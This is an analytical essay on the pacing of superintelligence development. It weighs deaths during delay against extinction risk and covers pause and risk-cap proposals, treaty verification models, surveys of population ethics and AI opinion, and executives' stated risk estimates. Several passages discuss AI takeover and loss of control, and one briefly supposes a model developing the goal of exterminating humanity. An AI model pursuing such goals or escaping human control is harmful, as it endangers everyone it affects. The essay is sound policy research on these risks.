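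If Ann instead sets the value of an immediate launch to 1 on both views, she and Ben disagree. Her best delay is 1.5 years, no matter how many people the future might contain. Ben's best delay is 9.1 years if births continue for a thousand years, and 29 years if they continue for a billion. To agree with Ann whatever the size of the future, Ben would have to cap the total weight he gives future people, so that each of them counted for less when there were more of them.

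Ann and Ben would also change their minds for different reasons. A convincing argument against the total view would lead Ann to choose an earlier date, but evidence that humanity could settle other galaxies would not change her choice. That evidence would give Ben a reason to wait longer, because he has already decided how much each future person counts.

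## Turning a preferred pace into policy

A preferred launch date still has to be turned into policy, because nobody can simply set the date. Companies, governments and investors all influence it, and they want different things. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI, rather than any single lab, company or interest group.

Bostrom adds that the best date may be impossible to achieve, or achievable only by methods that could make the timing much worse. Some policies with other aims would probably also slow AI a little, such as limits on chip exports, taxes on data centres and laws that make it harder to lay off workers. Whether that side effect is welcome depends partly on whether we consider only existing people or all future generations.

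### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. In several of them, the work could move to secret projects, less careful companies or less cooperative states instead of stopping. Some countries might cheat on an agreement to pause, and accusations of cheating could lead to conflict. These outcomes are bad whether we count only existing people or all future generations, because people die during the delay and the eventual launch may be more dangerous.

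Unused computing power is another danger of a pause. Chip production and algorithm research might continue, and developers could use the accumulated computing power and better algorithms as soon as the pause ended. AI would then improve in a sudden jump, with no chance for people to learn from the systems in between. In an extreme case, the pause would last until superintelligence could run on consumer hardware, when no government could control it.

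A pause that exempted national security would shift AI work from companies to the military. Bostrom expects this shift to increase the focus on weapons, reduce public oversight and raise the risk that a small group uses AI to seize power. Even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause could make governments more aware of AI's strategic importance and so intensify the race to develop it.

A pause could also become permanent, or the institutions that enforce it could push the world towards totalitarianism. How much these risks matter depends on whose interests count. To a 60-year-old, a 40-year ban is practically the same as a permanent one. Later generations would lose little from a 40-year ban, but almost everything from a permanent ban or a dictatorship that nobody could remove.

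The remaining items on Bostrom's list are mostly political. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. If campaigners predict a disaster that doesn't happen, they lose credibility. Companies might unite to defend themselves and push safety researchers aside. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, and some of it could happen without a pause, since an unrestrained race would also draw in the military. His list is a good reason to design a pause carefully, but it doesn't show that pausing is worse than racing.

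### Who pauses, and for how long

Bostrom compares three kinds of pause. In the simplest, the leading developer uses its lead to do extra safety work. This needs no new laws or inspectors, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But it can't last longer than the lead, which Bostrom estimates at a few months.

A national moratorium could last longer, but it brings more bureaucracy and a greater risk of militarisation. Bostrom thinks it is more likely to become permanent if it grows out of a mass movement against AI than if officials introduce it for technical reasons. A law that allowed a system to launch once it met safety standards might be better in theory, but the standards would be hard to write.

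An international ban that also covered military projects would leave AI developers nowhere to move their work, which makes it the kind of ban most likely to become permanent. Bostrom also describes a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. It thinks an international agreement could provide years of extra time, and potentially decades.

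These limits make people who count future generations depend much more on diplomacy than people who count only those alive now. In the example with a 50 percent risk today, the best pause for people alive now lasted about 1.3 years, starting once the system exists, and a leading country could almost manage that alone. The delay that gave humanity its best chance of survival was 29 years, which would need an international agreement.

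### Proposals for a slower pace

The AI Futures Project has made both an international and a domestic proposal. In *AI 2040*, the group recommends, rather than predicts, a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group believes people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. However, the pause may continue indefinitely if nobody has worked out how to make AI reliably share human goals, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo.

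*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also proposes halting dangerous advances until development can go ahead safely, while people keep access to current AI. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive can easily accept an open-ended condition like this, but someone who counts only people alive today would want to know how many decades meeting it might take.

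The domestic proposal gives the US government four options:

- **A temporary halt:** companies stop improving their models, for instance by using all their computing power to serve customers.
- **Minimum shares:** companies use, say, 70 percent of their computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish. Publication discourages them from passing off other research as safety work, since competitors would get the results for free.
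- **Older models for AI research:** companies may use AI to help build new AI only if the model finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.
- **A cap on risk:** independent assessors estimate the danger, and no company may exceed, for example, a 1 percent existential risk per month.

If governments can run the cap well, the group prefers it because it rewards companies for making AI safer and not just for slowing down. But it is also the easiest option to abuse. Companies would pressure the assessors, and a hostile government could use the assessors' judgements to punish a company it disliked.

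Under a limit of 1 percent a month, three companies that each ran this risk for 18 months would together have a 42 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. In the group's own example, pacing similarly reduces the risk of an irreversible AI takeover from 75 percent to about 40 percent. The group calls the limit "enormously high" but defends it as what the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China. In the basic timing models, the highest risk at which launching was justified was 18.6 percent for people alive today and 0.9 percent for humanity. A 40 percent risk would be unacceptable on either view if it were possible to wait longer without a rival launching first.

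### What a limit on risk would cost

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can promise to limit both monthly risk and delay. The model covers the period between AI that can do all of a company's programming and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months.

Gan separates two sources of danger, much as Trammell and Aschenbrenner do. State hazard grows each month that a model of a given capability is in use, and step hazard comes from each advance to a stronger model. A pause stops step hazard, but state hazard continues. Slowing down therefore reduces total danger only if researchers learn enough in the extra time. If they learned nothing, minimum shares for customers and safety would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a rule requiring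 older models for AI research would raise it by 16.8 points.

The model's main policy begins with a year in which all computing power goes to safety research. Development then resumes at its original speed. Because computing power doubles every six months in the model, development at that speed now uses an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. Every advance arrives a year late. The policy reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services, including everything they would have received in the first two years.

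These terms are attractive for people now alive as well as for later generations. Cutting the risk from 75 to 8 percent would prevent about 5.5 billion expected deaths among people now alive. By comparison, 63 million people die in a year of delay. Even if the risk at full speed were only 5 percent, the same proportional cut would prevent about 366 million expected deaths.

But the result depends on how much safety research achieves, which nobody has measured. Gan takes the 75 percent, and the 40 percent that pacing might achieve, from the AI Futures Project's example. Gan then sets the rate of safety progress to fit those two numbers, and calls the scenario's magnitudes "judgments, not estimates". At that rate, a year of ordinary safety research removes 64 percent of later danger, whereas most of the earlier examples assumed 10 percent. The 8 percent result allows for research about 30 percent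 less productive than this. If research could be more than 43 percent less productive, no rule could guarantee both promises.

Such fast progress would also bring the two views closer together. With a starting risk of 75 percent and progress of 64 percent a year, the basic timing models give a best delay of 3.4 years for people alive today and 6.4 years for humanity, if other dangers carry a 0.1 percent yearly extinction risk. Both are longer than the one-year delay that an American lead might allow.

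In the main scenario of Gan's model, a 12-month pause works best at the start of the 18 months. If safety research became three times as productive by the end and half of what researchers had learned earlier became useless, it would be best to begin the pause after about nine months. The final risk would then be 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. The main scenario's early pause hardly conflicts with Bostrom's preference for a late one, because Gan's 18 months begin only once AI can do all the programming.

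In Gan's model, unused computing power is less of a problem than Bostrom fears. Even if researchers learned nothing during a 12-month pause at the start, the chance of catastrophe would fall by 4.7 percentage points, because developers would afterwards move through each dangerous level faster. But Gan assumes that a given advance is equally dangerous at any speed. People who worry about a sudden jump think faster advances are more dangerous, and if they are right, the benefit could disappear.

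### Agreements between rivals

A limit on risk in one country can backfire if another country keeps racing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) puts the chance of catastrophe at 80 percent when two countries race at full speed. If the leader alone adopts a monthly risk limit, the chance rises to 97 percent, because the leader slows down most when AI is most dangerous and its less careful rival can catch up. If the leader instead devotes fixed shares of its computing power, 5 percent to making AI more capable and 25 percent to safety, the chance falls to 41 percent. The AI Futures Project would loosen its cap if China sped up, which might avoid the worst of this effect, but the result is still a reason to avoid a rigid limit.

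If both countries pause for 12 months and continue their safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls to 27 percent, then to 2.3 percent after 36 months and 1.5 percent after 48. People who count only the living should therefore support the first three years. The fourth year would prevent about 66 million expected deaths from AI, but about 63 million people would die during that year, so the living would gain about as much as they lost. Anyone who also counts future generations would want to continue the pause.

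These figures assume that whichever country finishes first also ends the danger from the other country's AI. Without that assumption, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 7 percent.

Countries also have to keep to the pause. Since computing power keeps growing, the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a country that secretly resumes development can catch up. At first, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. After two years of pausing, it would need only 5.7 months. A country that gets caught loses its head start, so at the beginning a 32 percent chance of detection in time is enough to deter cheating. But as the time to respond shrinks, inspections have to become more intensive and eventually cost more than the agreement is worth to its members.

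In Gan's main example this happens after 18.9 months. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, the agreement can last 25.5 months, and if inspections cost half as much, it can last 31.8 months. It fails sooner when the rivals are more evenly matched. The payoffs and inspection costs are illustrative, so these figures are not forecasts of how long a treaty would survive. But they suggest that a pause of decades would need cheaper inspections or limits on the growth of computing power.

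Roussel and colleagues consider whether two self-interested states would agree to pause at all. Racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe and pausing carries none. A great deal depends on how bad losing control of AI would be compared with how good a safe victory would be. If the states are equally capable and the winner takes everything, their formulas give these results for the case in which capability predicts the winner fairly reliably:

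| Cost of losing control, relative to the benefit of winning safely | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 times | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 times | Each pauses if it trusts the other to pause |
| More than 8.9 times | Each pauses whatever the other does |

When one state is well ahead, the leader may want to pause while the other still gains from racing.

A government that counts only its living citizens might well end up in the first row. If extinction would take 40 years of life from each of them and victory would add centuries, the harm from losing control is small compared with the gain from winning. But if the losing state still received two-thirds of the winner's benefits, a joint pause would be stable however small the harm from catastrophe. A credible promise to share new medicines could therefore make a pause easier to agree on. The model leaves out the people who die during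 a pause, so it understates the harm of waiting to people alive today.

### What both views support

Some measures make sense whether or not future generations count, while others depend heavily on it.

| Measure | If only people alive now count | If all future generations count |
|---|---|---|
| A short pause once the system exists | Worthwhile if the risk is still above the launch threshold | Worthwhile, but probably too short |
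| A monthly cap on risk | Useful if it doesn't block a fairly safe launch | Useful, with a stricter cap |
| More safety research | Makes the launch safer and often sooner | Does the same, with more at stake |
| Faster medical progress without superintelligence | Saves lives during the wait | Makes a longer wait easier to accept |
| A pause of several decades | Usually too costly unless ageing slows first | Worthwhile if safety keeps improving and the pause can end |

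Preparing for a pause should also appeal to both sides, because it doesn't commit anyone to a date. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI talks with China to draft joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways to check compliance. The AI Futures Project wants companies to start with a small pilot that devotes 5 to 20 percent of their computing power to safety research. Its members disagree about whether aggressive pacing should begin now, but they all support trying a moderate version.

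Medical progress does the most to reduce the conflict between the two views. In the basic model, with a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the best delay for people alive today would rise from 8 months to 6.6 years if ordinary medicine halved the death rate. Some of this progress could come from AI that works only on biology. But the same tools might help someone design a virus, and a higher risk of extinction during the wait would be a reason to launch sooner.

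Pauses lasting decades remain divisive. In that example, the 29-year delay that is best for humanity would cut the life expectancy of people alive today by more than a third. No treaty design removes that conflict, although better medicine would reduce it.

### Could cryonics make waiting cheaper?

Cryonics stores people at very low temperatures after they die, in the hope that future technology can revive them. If it worked, people who died before the launch could still benefit from it, so people alive today would lose less from a delay. But a failed launch would presumably end their chance of revival too.

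Nobody has revived a human or any other mammal from this kind of storage. The best evidence that it might be possible comes from single organs. In 2023, Zonghu Han and colleagues reported storing rat kidneys at about −150°C for up to 100 days, then rewarming them and transplanting them into rats. The transplanted kidneys kept the rats alive. A human brain is about a thousand times heavier than a rat kidney, so it is much harder to cool and rewarm evenly.

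Revival might not require the original brain to work again, if its structure still held the person's memories and a computer could reproduce them. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, Emil Kendziorra and Andrew McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?* (2025). The median estimate was about a 40 percent chance that a working emulation could in theory be made from a preserved brain. This estimate is little guide to the prospects of people now in storage, many of whose brains went without oxygen for hours before cooling. It also leaves open whether the emulation would be the same person or a copy, which is crucial for anyone who values a successful launch for its effect on particular people.

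We can add cryonics to the basic timing model by assuming that some of the people who die while waiting will be revived after a successful launch. With a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the best delay for people alive today rises from 8 months to about a year and a half if a tenth of those who die are revived, and to 7.4 years if half are.

Practically no one who dies today is cryonically preserved, and only a few hundred people ever have been. If 1 percent of those who died chose cryonics and it worked for 40 percent of them, the best delay would grow by less than two weeks. Preservation costs from about $28,000 to more than $200,000 per person, so preserving everyone who dies would cost at least $1.8 trillion a year unless mass production made it much cheaper. Research into better preservation would cost far less and seems worth funding, but for now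 cryonics is a weak reason to accept a longer wait.

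## Finding out what decision-makers and the public value

Few people have heard of the person-affecting or impersonal view, but many may lean towards one of them. A democratic government would struggle to defend a launch date for superintelligence that rests on a view few voters share. Psychologists have asked the public how good it is to create happy people and how bad extinction would be, and pollsters have asked how fast AI should develop. Nobody seems to have combined these questions by asking when superintelligence should launch and for whose sake.

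### Is it good to add a happy person?

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, tested Narveson's claim that adding a happy person is neutral. They asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of a million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy, and then to imagine adding one person who would live either in bliss or in misery. Participants rated the change from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), where 4 meant equally good. The average was 5.06 for the happy person and 3.08 for the miserable one. If participants had agreed with Narveson, the average for the happy person should have been close to 4.

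A second experiment, with 369 people, gave a similar result. Adding a happy person scored 5.64 when the world was empty and 4.74 when it had 10 billion people. Fewer than 2 percent of participants said that the question made no sense or that they didn't know.

These are averages, and a score of 4.74 could come from a minority who answered 6 or 7 while everyone else answered 4. A study by the economist Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues cite, instead measured how many people held each view. Participants considered a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75 percent thought that both the child's possible happiness and suffering were morally relevant, and only 15 percent thought that suffering alone was. The strict asymmetry therefore seems to be a minority view, at least when people consider one child at a time.

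The public doesn't seem to hold the total view either. Caviola and colleagues asked 402 people to compare happy civilisations of different sizes, each lasting millions of years. Participants preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to 10 billion, even though they had accepted that overpopulation would cause no problems. Their median ideal size was 1.5 million. Bostrom's argument from trillions of lives would probably not move them much. But the civilisations being compared lasted equally long, so the study doesn't show how much people value a longer future, which extinction would prevent.

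### How bad would extinction be?

Parfit proposed a way to find out whether someone cares about more than the people who die. He compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills most people, and one that kills everyone. Someone who counts only deaths will think the difference between the first two outcomes is much greater than the difference between the last two, because it involves far more deaths. Someone who thinks the second difference is greater must care about something else that extinction would destroy.

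In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States this question, with the smaller catastrophe killing 80 percent of people. Different groups got different versions. The table shows how many in each group found the second step worse, counting only people who ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last.

| Version | UK | US |
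|---|---|---|
| 80 or 100 percent of people die | 23% | 19% |
| The same, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| The same, but any survivors' descendants enjoy a very long utopia | 77% | 67% |
| 80 or 100 percent of people become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| 80 or 100 percent of zebras die | 44% | 35% |

Without prompting, most people answer as if only the deaths mattered. Schubert and colleagues think this is partly because people feel strongly for the victims and partly because they don't think about what comes later. Of 28 people who had made existential risk their main cause, 24 found the second step worse without prompting.

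The utopian version is the closest to the choice about superintelligence, since a successful launch is supposed to lead to a long and very good future. It seems to favour the impersonal view, but its wording pushed participants in that direction. It described a future "better than today in every conceivable way", and nobody told participants that people who never exist can't miss it. It also mentioned the loss of all human knowledge and culture, which someone can mourn without thinking that more happy lives make the world better.

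*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that 66 to 70 percent of participants in the United States and China thought extinction within 100 years would be bad. Most of the others said it would be neither good nor bad. The reasons that Americans endorsed most strongly included the loss of human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died.

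Of 185 Americans asked about extinction alone, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another 251 ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

This might mean that people put the living first, or just that they think extinction is unlikely. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent and said it would have to be 30 percent to become the top priority. In an experiment with 1,000 people, some first considered a threat to a city of a million. This lowered the median chance of human extinction they required to make it the top priority from 20 to 9.5 percent, yet they gave extinction no more priority over other issues than the rest did. People don't seem to set their priorities by multiplying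 probabilities and stakes, so we can't easily infer their ethics from their priorities. Coleman and colleagues also say they didn't rigorously examine how much people favour those already alive.

### Polls on slowing or banning AI

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In an AP-NORC poll from September 2026, 64 percent said so, while 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). An Economist/YouGov poll in May had put "too fast" at 71 percent (Tech Newsday, 2026, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*). *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) described a survey of voters in which only half said "too fast".

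Support for a ban is harder to measure. The 64 percent figure that Roussel and colleagues cite comes from a survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) shows that participants first read a description of "superhuman AI" that included the claims that proponents expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. The 64 percent includes the 30 percent of participants who thought nobody should ever develop it, so only about a third of participants wanted to wait for proof of safety. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that only 5 percent wanted development as quickly as possible.

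Later polls also found majorities against superintelligence. Shortly before the midterm elections, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of US voters opposed companies building it. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) describes support for a bill that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI down without stopping it.

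The choice of alternatives may explain much of the difference. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) asked 1,007 likely voters about a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 to 17 percent, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 to 21 percent. Many people who back a ban in a yes-or-no question may therefore just want some rules. A preference for standards is also weak evidence about the best launch date, since one voter might expect companies to meet them in a year and another in thirty.

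Poll questions about extinction vary just as much. In 2023, 43 percent of respondents to a YouGov poll were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause it, according to Roussel and colleagues. The Future of Life Institute cites 37 percent from March 2025. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that by September 2026, 73 percent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The wording differed, so the increase may be smaller than it looks. *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (Lange and Rozen, 2026) reports that when Reuters and Ipsos repeated a question about increased use of AI, the share who were worried rose only from 68 percent in 2023 to 73 percent in June 2026.

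People can also be concerned about AI without expecting the worst. In the poll reported in Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023), 61 percent agreed that AI could threaten civilisation. In YouGov (2026), only 22 percent of Americans agreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence.

### Fear for oneself or for future generations

People can want slower AI for reasons that have nothing to do with future generations. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that BusinessWorld reported, 71 percent feared that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. In the AP-NORC poll, respondents were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. Even people who want a pause because AI might kill everyone may be thinking mainly of themselves and their children.

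When Bryson Gillette asked about reasons, 66 percent considered the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. But 65 percent said the same about the concentration of power and 61 percent about the transformation of society, so we can't tell from the answers which fear matters most. Fifty-eight percent considered "ending disease, aging, and death" a good reason to develop it. In a separate question about AI that only matched human experts, 83 percent considered curing diseases a good reason for development. The two questions concerned different kinds of AI, but the gap suggests that cures appeal to people more than ending ageing does. That weakens the person-affecting case for hurrying, which depends heavily on ending ageing.

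Age offers a rough test of self-interest. If people chose a pace to maximise their own remaining years, the old should be the most impatient. But the AI Policy Institute found that 73 percent of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 percent of those under 35. In a Bentley University and Gallup survey reported by Semafor, however, younger adults were more negative than adults overall. Nearly half of those under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten of all adults.

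Neither poll suggests that older people are demanding an early launch to live longer. Perhaps they don't believe AI will extend their lives, don't want it to, or are thinking of their grandchildren. The polls fit all three explanations, and only the third involves concern for later generations.

### AI researchers and academic experts

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 and published the results in a journal in 2025. They asked which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally. About 35 percent chose a slower rate, 27 percent the current one and 38 percent a faster one. Respondents were split even though they were asked to consider humanity as a whole and did not have to worry about rivals getting ahead. "The current rate" meant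 the rate in 2023, so the same researchers might answer differently now.

The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked nearly 1,800 philosophers 100 questions, but none on population ethics. When it asked whether they would choose immortality, 45 percent said they would and 41 percent said they wouldn't. Since philosophers are this divided about living forever, we can't take for granted that everyone alive would value an extra thousand years as much as Bostrom's basic model assumes.

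Economists have given more precise answers. Moritz Drupp and colleagues (2018) surveyed over 200 experts on the discount rate for long-term public projects. The median was 2 percent a year, mostly because the experts expected later people to be richer and so gain less from extra money. The median for pure impatience alone was 0.5 percent, and the most common answer was zero.

In the example where the best AI delay for humanity's survival was 29 years, discounting at 0.5 percent a year shortens it to about 12 years, and discounting at 2 percent shortens it to less than two. The lower rate seems more appropriate here, since living in a rich society doesn't make a person's life less valuable.

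Legal scholars also want to give the future more weight. Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter surveyed 516 of them around the world and found that they thought the law should protect people in the distant future about three times as much as it did.

Researchers know much less about the views of the people who could change the pace. Company employees chose whether to sign *Pacing the Frontier*, so the number who did doesn't show what their colleagues think. The signatures also don't show whether the signers were worried about their own lives or about later generations. There seems to be no published survey of AI company leaders' views on population ethics, and apparently no one has asked legislators or senior officials to weigh deaths during a delay against the loss of future generations.

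### What governments and individuals do

One can also infer what people value from how they behave. Some defenders of faster AI development argue that society mostly cares about people alive now. They point out that governments borrow to pay for today's services and leave the debt to later taxpayers, that governments spend far more on healthcare than on preventing extinction, and that people are having fewer children.

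Official discount rates seem to support this. For most of the past two decades, US regulators have used rates of 3 and 7 percent. At 7 percent, a benefit a century away counts for about a thousandth of the same benefit today. But a high rate doesn't prove indifference to later people. In 2003 the British Treasury adopted a standard rate of 3.5 percent, of which 2 points are for economic growth, 1 is for the risk of catastrophe and only half a point is for impatience.

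Public debt is weak evidence too, because later taxpayers also inherit the schools and railways that the borrowing paid for and will probably be richer. Birth rates reflect what people want for their own families, which can differ from what they want for humanity.

At least in Jones's central case, governments spend far less on preventing extinction than would be justified even if only people alive today counted, so their low spending isn't evidence that they favor existing people over future generations. It may instead come from disbelief in the risk, short election cycles or the hope that another country will pay.

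Critics of the argument from conduct add that governments do plan for people who aren't born yet, for example by storing nuclear waste so that it stays contained for centuries. And conduct, taken at face value, would prove too much. Governments also care little about living people in other countries, and they fund little research that aims explicitly at ageing. Anyone who concludes from their budgets that future people don't count should also conclude that foreigners hardly count and that slowing ageing isn't a priority. (Defenders of speed can reply that much ordinary medicine, and even campaigns against smoking, slows the damage of ageing under another name.)

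The critics' better reply is that people want institutions to do better than they do now. The surveys provide some support for this. The median American in Coleman and colleagues' study thought that 2 percent of global income went towards reducing extinction risk and that 11 percent should. The legal scholars likewise wanted much more protection for future people than they believed the law provided. But neither surveys nor conduct gives a reliable weight for future generations, because survey respondents can ask for more spending without having to pay for it, and conduct shows what people settle for under pressure.

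### Questions that would separate the motives

A better survey would make participants choose between launch dates and give them the facts, so that researchers wouldn't mistake disagreement about the risk for disagreement about ethics. Researchers could use the earlier example, in which a launch today has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and a launch in ten years has a 5 percent chance. In that example, waiting leads to about 190 million more expected deaths among people alive today.

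They could then describe different futures to randomly chosen groups. One group would be told that, for unrelated reasons, no more children will be born after the ten years. The other groups would be told that births will continue at 132 million a year, for a length of time that differs by group. The table shows how much the life of someone born later would have to count, compared with a living person's, for waiting to be the better choice.

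| Births continue for | Extra later lives expected from waiting | Weight at which waiting is better |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 200 million | Over 95% |
| 100 years | 660 million | Over 29% |
| 1,000 years | 6.6 billion | Over 3% |
| 10,000 years | 66 billion | Over 0.3% |

If participants chose the same date in every group, they would not be waiting for the sake of future people. Some would probably prefer to wait even in the group with no more births, perhaps because they think causing deaths is worse than allowing them. The researchers could subtract the delay chosen in that group from the delays chosen in the others.

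The choice would also have to leave out participants' own interests, for example by being set in the year 2300, when they and everyone they know will be dead. To find out whether people care about future lives or human culture, the researchers could tell some participants that a small settlement on another planet will preserve the culture whatever happens on Earth. They could also ask participants who want slower AI development in real life whether they would still want it if the government guaranteed their income.

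A single question might be enough for busy officials and executives: how much would a year's delay have to reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile? Someone who counts every living person's death equally and ignores future people should answer about 0.8 percentage points. Someone who also counts a thousand years of future births in full should answer about 0.05 percentage points. Participants in one online argument about pausing AI guessed at the common-sense answer or the one governments would give, and their guesses ranged from 0.01 to 1 percentage point.

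However, a respondent may give a low answer either because they care a lot about future people or because they think deaths in old age aren't very bad. Researchers could tell these apart by asking the question twice, once where most of the people who die during the wait are elderly and once where most are children.

Executives might also give whichever answer suited their company, so they would need to reply anonymously. Anonymity would be hard to arrange because so few people run the leading AI companies that colleagues might recognise their answers.

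## Judging whether an AI company's position is coherent

Several AI executives have said publicly whom AI will help, how dangerous it is and how fast it should develop. These statements give us some evidence of their values, even without a survey. Outsiders can also see some of what their companies do, so they can check whether the statements are consistent with each other and whether the companies act as if they believed them.

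### A low bar to clear

A company's position on pace has four parts: the people it says AI will benefit, its stated chance of catastrophe, its view of how quickly safety work reduces that chance, and the speed at which it develops AI. The position is coherent if someone who sincerely accepted the first three could still choose that speed. A coherent position can still be badly wrong, since a company that saw no danger in superintelligence could race towards it without contradicting itself.

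Someone whose statements from different years conflict may simply have changed their mind, which is reasonable if they can point to something new and relevant. A conflict between words and conduct is harder to interpret. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. That same year he launched xAI, now part of his company SpaceX, to build such models. Signing the letter and launching the company are consistent, because someone can want everybody to stop and still compete if nobody does. But the letter contains no argument that competing was the right response.

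### Who is supposed to benefit

Amodei predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He thought this might double the human lifespan to 150. Medicine might then keep improving fast enough for most people now alive to live as long as they wanted, though he stressed that biology might not allow it. The people who gain in this passage are today's patients and his friends' children.

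Amodei's later essays about danger focus on humanity as a whole. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) describes AI as a test of humanity as a species and lists several ways a model might develop the goal of exterminating us. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June) compares current models to aircraft and drugs, which can kill many people but don't threaten humanity as a whole. Amodei thought that larger threat might arrive "perhaps relatively soon". When he wrote about the benefits in September, he used personal examples, writing that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later and that he himself had survived a cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago.

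OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that artificial general intelligence would benefit all of humanity and said the company's primary duty was to humanity. "Humanity" can mean the eight billion people alive now or everyone who will ever live, so readers with opposite views about future generations can both approve of the promise. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company wanted AI to help humanity flourish as fully as possible in the universe, which sounds closer to the impersonal view. In November 2026 he listed nearer-term benefits, such as treatments for diseases and stronger national security.

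Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help end disease within about a decade. Musk founded SpaceX to settle other planets, partly so that humanity could survive a disaster on Earth, a goal that only makes sense for someone who cares about later generations.

| Company | Main beneficiaries in its leaders' statements | Stated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Today's patients and their children | 25% that AI goes very badly (its chief executive); over 10% for extinction (a research leader) |
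| OpenAI | "All of humanity" | No figure from its chief executive |
| Google DeepMind | Patients | "Pretty high" (Google's chief executive) |
| xAI | Humanity's long-term future | Up to 20% |

### What the risk figures measure

Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that Amodei gave the 25 percent figure on stage in September 2025, along with a 75 percent chance that things would go "really, really well". He was asked for the chance that AI destroys humanity, but he answered with the chance that AI goes badly. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Someone could therefore say 25 percent and expect extinction in only a small part of those cases.

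According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, gave a more specific estimate. He put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent and added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. This is one researcher's opinion, and it covers AI from every company. But Hubinger is senior at Anthropic and his figure is for extinction, so 10 to 25 percent seems a fair range to use for the company.

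These figures are forecasts, so they presumably allow for the safety work the speaker expects before superintelligence arrives and estimate the risk on the expected launch date rather than today. The launch formulas can then show how much longer people should wait after that date. For living people, the table uses the basic models with either Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent a year or the actual rate of about 0.8 percent. For humanity's survival, it uses the model with a background extinction hazard of 0.1 percent a year.

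| Risk at the expected launch | Yearly safety progress | Extra delay for the living, Bostrom's death rate | Extra delay for the living, actual death rate | Extra delay for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | None | 4.6 years | 22 years |
| 10% | 50% | 1.6 years | 3.3 years | 6.1 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years | 29 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 7.1 years |
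| 25% | 10% | 2.8 years | 13 years | 31 years |
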